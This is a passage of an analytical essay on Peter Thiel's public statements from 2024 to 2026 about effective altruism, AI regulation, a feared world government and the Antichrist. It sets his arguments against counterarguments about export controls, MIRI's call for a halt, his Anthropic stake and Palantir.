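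In both interviews he suggested that the party has reason to fear this technology, but the policies that follow are different. An American pause would give China an advantage if China pressed on, but it would harm America much less if China held itself back, and effective altruists who want a pause would then have a stronger case. The LessWrong user who transcribed the podcast praised Thiel for making this argument as well as he could, even though Thiel was an early investor in both OpenAI and DeepMind.

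Effective altruists' own work on China does not fit the February claim well. Toner spent nine months in Beijing in 2019 studying Chinese AI, according to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. She then helped set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million, according to the profile *Helen Toner*. Researchers at the center argued for keeping advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of this equipment and the most advanced AI chips to China, restrictions the party is very unlikely to have wanted.

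That answer is incomplete, because someone can support export controls and also want American laboratories to slow down. But a person who wants both is trying to stop China from catching up in the meantime. Thiel complained to Rogan that the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, was pushing for "Global Compute Governance", meaning international rules on the computing power that AI needs. Such rules would bind Chinese laboratories as well as American ones.

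### "Winning the argument"

Thiel told Rogan that he did not like effective altruists or Luddites, but that "this time around they are winning the arguments". He was talking mostly about persuasion. He said the frightening story about AI was far more compelling, and that the technology's supporters in Silicon Valley were doing a poor job of convincing ordinary people it would be good for them. If the story ended with humans heading for the glue factory like horses, he said, he would probably want to become a Luddite too. He expected governments to regulate or outlaw AI, as they had many other inventions.

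In a Hoover Institution interview on October 8, 2024, Thiel said he was not on the Luddite side but believed that, if he had to score the debate, "the effective altruists are winning the argument". He meant that AI has many dangerous "corner cases" (unusual situations in which a normally working system fails), that nobody quite knows how it will behave, and that people should therefore be really careful. He gave the example of an armed drone. An enemy can jam the link to its human operator, so an army has good reason to let the drone act by itself. Some of these weapons might favour whoever strikes first, and the US and China are already in an arms race.

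Yudkowsky argues for much more than this. Thiel set aside the idea of a godlike intelligence as "futuristic transhumanist nonsense", although at Stanford in 2022 he had acknowledged that aligning a superhuman AI might be a very deep problem. Many generals and arms-control experts would accept what he conceded in October 2024, which did not include the claim on which MIRI bases its call for a halt.

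He could grant this and still oppose the movement, because even if AI is dangerous, stopping it may not be safer. In Miami he had said he was much more worried about the people trying to stop AI than about AI itself, because anything powerful enough to stop it is probably also powerful enough to destroy the world. He also said he would favour AI even if someone convinced him that it would replace workers instead of helping them, since he expects things to go badly without it. He told Rogan that regulators are good at stopping things. His evidence was that medicine has made no progress on curing dementia in 40 or 50 years, but that could equally mean dementia is very hard to cure.

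But in the same interviews Thiel gave up part of his older case against caution. In 2015 he had mainly blamed regulation for stagnation, but by 2024 he thought fear was an important cause and partly reasonable. He told Rogan that nuclear power really stalled because India got the bomb in the 1970s, which showed how easily a country could turn civilian reactor technology into weapons. Commenters on LessWrong objected that enriching uranium is the greater danger. Thiel also said that if technology had kept accelerating in every field, the whole world might have blown up by now. Anyone who believes that accepts that slowing a technology can sometimes save lives, and has to explain why AI should be an exception.

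In the Hoover interview, Thiel also criticised people who worry about existential risk for not being apocalyptic enough, because most of them worry about only one risk. He suggested putting them all in a room to fight out which risks matter most. This is a fair criticism of many climate and anti-nuclear campaigners, but effective altruists specialise in comparing causes, and Toby Ord's 2020 book gives rough odds for each of the main risks. Thiel wanted to add a totalitarian world government to the list of risks.

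## Effective altruism in Thiel's account of the Antichrist, 2024 to 2026

Thiel made his case against world government in the second half of the October 2024 Hoover interview, the same interview in which he conceded that effective altruists were winning the argument about AI. He put it in terms of the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who deceives the world before the end of time. He uses the word loosely. It can mean someone who wants to rule the world, such as Nero or Napoleon, an ideology such as communism, or the final dictator of a global state. In the Hoover Institution transcript the argument runs roughly as follows:

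1. Some technologies, including nuclear weapons and AI, really could destroy civilization.
2. The remedy people implicitly have in mind for all of them is a world state strong enough to stop anyone from developing them. To control AI, it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
3. Nobody could check such a state or escape from it, because there would be "no outside left". Thiel compares it to East Germany without an exit.
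4. In stopping dangerous technology the state would also stop growth, and a society without growth turns nasty and autocratic.
5. Nobody would want this state for its own sake, but frightened people would accept it in exchange for "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians.

Thiel concludes that people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist, but far more about the Antichrist, because hardly anyone worries about it.

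Thiel presents the fifth premise as the solution to a plot hole in two novels of the early 1900s, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic man takes over the world, but neither author explains convincingly how. Thiel says the man just gives hypnotic speeches, and nobody can remember a word of them. In Thiel's account, people have been able to imagine weapons that might end civilization only since 1945, so the Antichrist could now take power "by talking about Armageddon all the time".

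The interviewer, Peter Robinson, played a clip from a 1946 film about the atom bomb, whose message was that the choice was one world or none. Thiel thinks "Antichrist or Armageddon" is the same choice in religious language. He finds this version more hopeful because both options sound terrible, so people will look for a third.

The years since 1946 suggest that there is a third option. The world has had neither a global government nor a nuclear war, and has relied on deterrence, treaties, inspections and some luck. That supports Thiel's hope but weakens his second premise, because governments limited a very dangerous technology without building a world state.

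He gave a partial answer in June 2025, in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. He said the US Food and Drug Administration in effect regulates drugs for the whole world because other countries defer to it. He also said that no one could design a small nuclear reactor and build it in Argentina, because the Argentines would wait for American regulators. National agencies can therefore have global reach. But a country can stop deferring to a foreign regulator, an option the subjects of Thiel's world state would not have. This part of the interview is about regulators in general and does not name effective altruists.

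His reason for putting the Antichrist first is weaker. He points out that people talk freely about Armageddon but find the word "Antichrist" bizarre, and infers that they neglect the danger of a one-world state. But many people worry about dictatorship even though they would never use the word "Antichrist". Bostrom, whose paper Thiel cites again in this interview, also discusses the danger of a one-world state.

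### Girard and the society without growth

Thiel takes much of his thinking about violence from René Girard, a French scholar of literature and religion who taught at Stanford. Girard held that people mostly want things because other people want them. Two children in a room full of toys will fight over the one that either of them picks up. As the rivalry spreads, it threatens to become a war of all against all, until the crowd turns on a single victim and kills or expels that person, which brings peace for a while. Girard thought Christianity had exposed this process by telling the story from the side of an innocent victim. In his view, modern societies can no longer use scapegoats with a clear conscience, so they have lost their old way of ending such conflicts.

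On this view, growth matters because it lets people get more without taking it from their neighbours. Thiel says a full programme of limits to growth would produce a "zero sum nasty Malthusian society", in which people become much nastier because "the pie won't grow".

Girard's theory gives only limited support to Thiel's conclusion. The children fight even though the room is full of toys, so buying more toys may not help. The conclusion follows more easily from ordinary economics, because when total income is fixed, one person's gain has to be another's loss. Even then it is only a tendency. Japan has grown very slowly since the early 1990s and remained peaceful and democratic, though it was already rich when the slowdown began.

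### Where effective altruism comes in

Robinson quoted Girard's remark that the Antichrist boasts of bringing the peace and tolerance that Christianity promised and failed to deliver. Thiel agreed, and said the Antichrist probably presents himself as a great humanitarian, "an extremely great philanthropist, as an effective altruist". Thiel was describing how the Antichrist would appear, not saying that effective altruists are the Antichrist.

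Thiel then qualified this, saying that such things are "not simply anti-Christian" and that they go wrong when they get too mixed up with state power. In his view, it is good to help a stranger as the Good Samaritan did, but forcing everyone to do so is close to the opposite. By that standard, most of what effective altruists do is fine. People who pledge part of their income to malaria charities, for example, are not forcing anyone. His objection applies only to those who want governments to restrain technology, some of whom have nothing to do with effective altruism.

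In August 2025 a member of the movement published a reconstruction of the full argument, without endorsing or criticizing it, and sent Thiel a draft, but he did not reply. In the religious version, the Antichrist will claim to bring peace and safety while creating a stagnant global state. AI is the only technology that might prevent stagnation, so the Antichrist will try to slow and regulate it. Effective altruists also want to do that, so they are the Antichrist. The last step is invalid because someone can share a policy with the Antichrist without being the Antichrist.

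The secular version is more plausible. Totalitarian governments often come to power by saying they need authority to protect people from some threat. So people should be suspicious of anyone who demands costly action against a threat that isn't very big. Work on AI safety fits this description if AI will not transform much and regulating it would sacrifice the only source of growth left. People should therefore accept somewhat more risk from new technology in return for more growth.

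This version is worth taking seriously, but it holds only if the threat is small, and Thiel's first premise is that the threat is real. If it is, the people warning about it may be would-be tyrants or may be right, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

Effective altruists can reply that most of their work on AI goes into technical research, safety tests and national policy, such as the chip export controls that Helen Toner's colleagues argued for, and does not aim at a world state. Some of them also study the danger that Thiel accuses them of ignoring. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group close to the movement, wrote a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. In an essay seeking a "dynamist" approach to AI safety, Toner makes many of Thiel's points about central control in secular terms. But MIRI does want an international halt, which somebody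 would have to enforce.

Another reply concerns Thiel's use of the Bible. He treats "peace and safety" as the Antichrist's slogan, but commentators usually read the verse as a description of complacency, in which people tell each other that all is well when destruction suddenly comes. The ESV Study Bible, a widely used edition, points readers to a passage in Jeremiah about false prophets who promise peace when there is none. On that reading, the person predicting catastrophe is in Jeremiah's position, and the investor who says AI is no great danger is closer to the false prophets.

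### The San Francisco lectures

Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, and transcripts leaked. *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, a critic's account in The Nerd Reich, reports that Reuters, the Guardian and the Washington Post also obtained the transcripts and confirmed that they were authentic. In the first lecture, on September 15, Thiel said that the Antichrist of the 17th or 18th century would have been a mad scientist, a Dr. Strangelove. He said that the Antichrist of the 21st century is a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Gizmodo. In the second lecture, according to Reason (2025), he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and said they argue for world government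 to stop science.

In these passages, Thiel names three people but does not name a movement. Thunberg is not an effective altruist, Yudkowsky is a rationalist, and Bostrom influenced effective altruists but did not speak for them. The charge of wanting to stop all science is also too broad, since neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom proposes that.

In a statement quoted in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, Yudkowsky replied that authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's view compatible with conventional belief. This may be true, but it does not answer Thiel's political argument, which a non-Christian could accept. The magazine Arc makes a more damaging historical point. Earlier candidates for Antichrist include the emperor Frederick II, Peter the Great, Mussolini and Pope John XXII, and Martin Luther gave the title to the papacy itself. Thiel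 is following a long tradition of applying the label to political opponents, and nearly everyone in that tradition has been wrong.

Thiel also reportedly told the San Francisco audience that he had urged Elon Musk to withdraw from the Giving Pledge, under which very rich people promise to give away at least half of their wealth. His reason was that Musk's money would go to left-wing non-profits chosen by Bill Gates. This is a complaint about who controls large foundations, which effective altruists often criticize too, though they usually conclude that donors should choose better charities rather than keep their money.

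### How important is AI?

Thiel told Douthat in June 2025 that AI was "more than a nothing burger" and less than a total transformation of society. He provisionally compared it to the internet in the late 1990s, and was not sure this would be enough to end the stagnation. He thinks a lack of intelligence is not what holds progress back, since the world already has many clever people and has been stuck anyway. In his view, this may be because it does not tolerate the eccentric ones, and a conformist AI would not change that.

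That estimate now looks too low. By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is a different kind of achievement from connecting people. The heads of AI companies are also behaving as though they were selling something more than a new internet. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of its models' abilities so that safety work could catch up, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call. Thiel could still be right that society is the bottleneck, since a treatment for dementia, unlike a proof, has to pass a clinical trial.

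The low estimate is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If AI matters about as much as the internet did, a global police state to control it would be absurd, but ordinary regulation would not reduce growth much, because AI would not end the stagnation anyway. He would presumably answer that a modest source of growth is valuable when it is the only one. He told Douthat that without AI, "there's just nothing going on".

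If AI matters much more than that, slowing it down does more harm, and so does getting it wrong. AI might also centralize power even without regulation. In Miami in 2024, Thiel said that if nothing mattered except the next generation of language models, a small number of players would probably dominate, and that he found this "somewhat uncomfortably centralizing". Someone who fears concentrated power has reason to want limits on those players too.

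### From Rome to Nashville

Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026 and to Rome in March. According to *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026), he said at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado on June 30 that Pope Leo XIV was inadvertently acting as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation. In Miami, he had said much the same about effective altruists. The National Catholic Reporter interpreted the Aspen remarks as reflecting his fear of a one-world government, though they were about the pope and regulation.

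By July he had also published an essay with Sam Wolfe. It describes the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who speaks of safety, ethics and global coordination, and appeals to existential risk to justify sweeping powers. Fortune (2026) objected that this is an extraordinarily precise description of everyone who wants to regulate Peter Thiel. He does have money at stake. McKay (2026), in *Peter Thiel*, mentions a $418 million portfolio focused on AI at his hedge fund alone. But he complained about centralized power years before the current boom, so the objection is a reason to check his argument carefully but not to think it false.

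Thiel again discussed effective altruism by name in Nashville, where he lectured in a Masonic lodge on four consecutive Mondays starting September 28, 2026. Smiley (2026) recalls in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that guards took away notebooks, pens and even Bibles at the door. Motycka says in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures* that the Nashville Scene still had recordings of the first lecture within an hour of its end.

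Politico obtained recordings of the first two lectures, and McKay quotes its report. Thiel spent a significant part of one lecture on effective altruism, and said its ideology "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". He had told Altman nearly the same thing about Yudkowsky in 2023, but now he blamed the movement by name. He objects to effective altruists as the people who would set up a world government to stop AI. McKay notes that Thiel's complaint does not seem to be about Bankman-Fried.

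Thiel also restated his third premise in Nashville. He said that a near-totalitarian world government with the power to stop all dangerous science "cannot easily be uncreated", and that nothing in history suggests such a "global prison warden" would willingly give up power. The Soviet Union dissolved, and East Germany, his own example, collapsed within months, but both had neighbours, which a world state would not. East Germans could watch West German television, and many left through Hungary once its border opened. This premise is probably the strongest part of his case, and it does not depend on AI being harmless or on anything in Revelation.

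### The stake in Anthropic

Seven months before the Nashville lectures, Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic that valued the company at $380 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). The firm invested $1.25 billion from a $4.6 billion fund, or more than a quarter of the fund, according to Shopifreaks' *Peter Thiel’s Founders Fund raises $6B for its largest-ever fund* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

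Of the leading AI companies, Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn, who like Thiel was a keynote speaker in 2013, led its first large funding round in 2021, and FTX invested about $500 million the following year. Amodei has also called for a slower pace, which is what Thiel warns against. Neither Tuddenham nor McKay quotes Thiel on Anthropic.

The investment makes it harder to believe that Thiel expects effective altruists to stop AI any time soon. It does not prove that he is insincere, because Founders Fund has several partners, and an investor can think a company's shares are cheap even if he considers its politics dangerous.

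### Palantir

Douthat raised the most personal objection in the 2025 interview, suggesting to Thiel that an Antichrist might find Palantir's surveillance technology very useful. Palantir sells software that helps governments combine and search their data. Smiley similarly thought that Thiel had made a case for himself in Nashville as a top candidate for Antichrist.

Palantir takes its name from the palantír, a seeing stone in *The Lord of the Rings* through which the wizard Saruman falls under the power of the Dark Lord. According to Huxiu's *彼得·蒂尔只相信一种自由* (2026), a Chinese commentary, Thiel replied at Aspen that Aragorn, the rightful king, also uses a stone and comes to no harm because he is a good man. By this reasoning, whether the tool does harm depends on who holds it. Huxiu answers that Saruman also began by believing he could handle the stone.

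Thiel had rejected the same reasoning in the Hoover interview. Robinson told him that Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, would accept very large government, even across borders, if it rested on Christian ethics. Thiel disagreed, saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely. His objection seems to apply equally to the claim that surveillance software is safe if its customers are good.

His defenders could say instead that Palantir supplies separate governments, which can still check one another, and that a state that can find a few dangerous people has less reason to watch everybody. Joe Lonsdale, another co-founder of Palantir, defends the project more generally in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. He argues that old religious models help people think about new problems, including what might hold back a catastrophe.

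Thiel himself uses one of those models, the *katechon*, a restraining force in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians that delays the Antichrist. He believes that American anti-communism played this part in the Cold War. On this view, software that strengthens the United States helps to hold off a world state. But he also told Robinson that the United States is "a natural candidate for both" *katechon* and Antichrist, because it is the centre of both globalization and the resistance to it. If so, Palantir could be strengthening the Antichrist as well as the restrainer.
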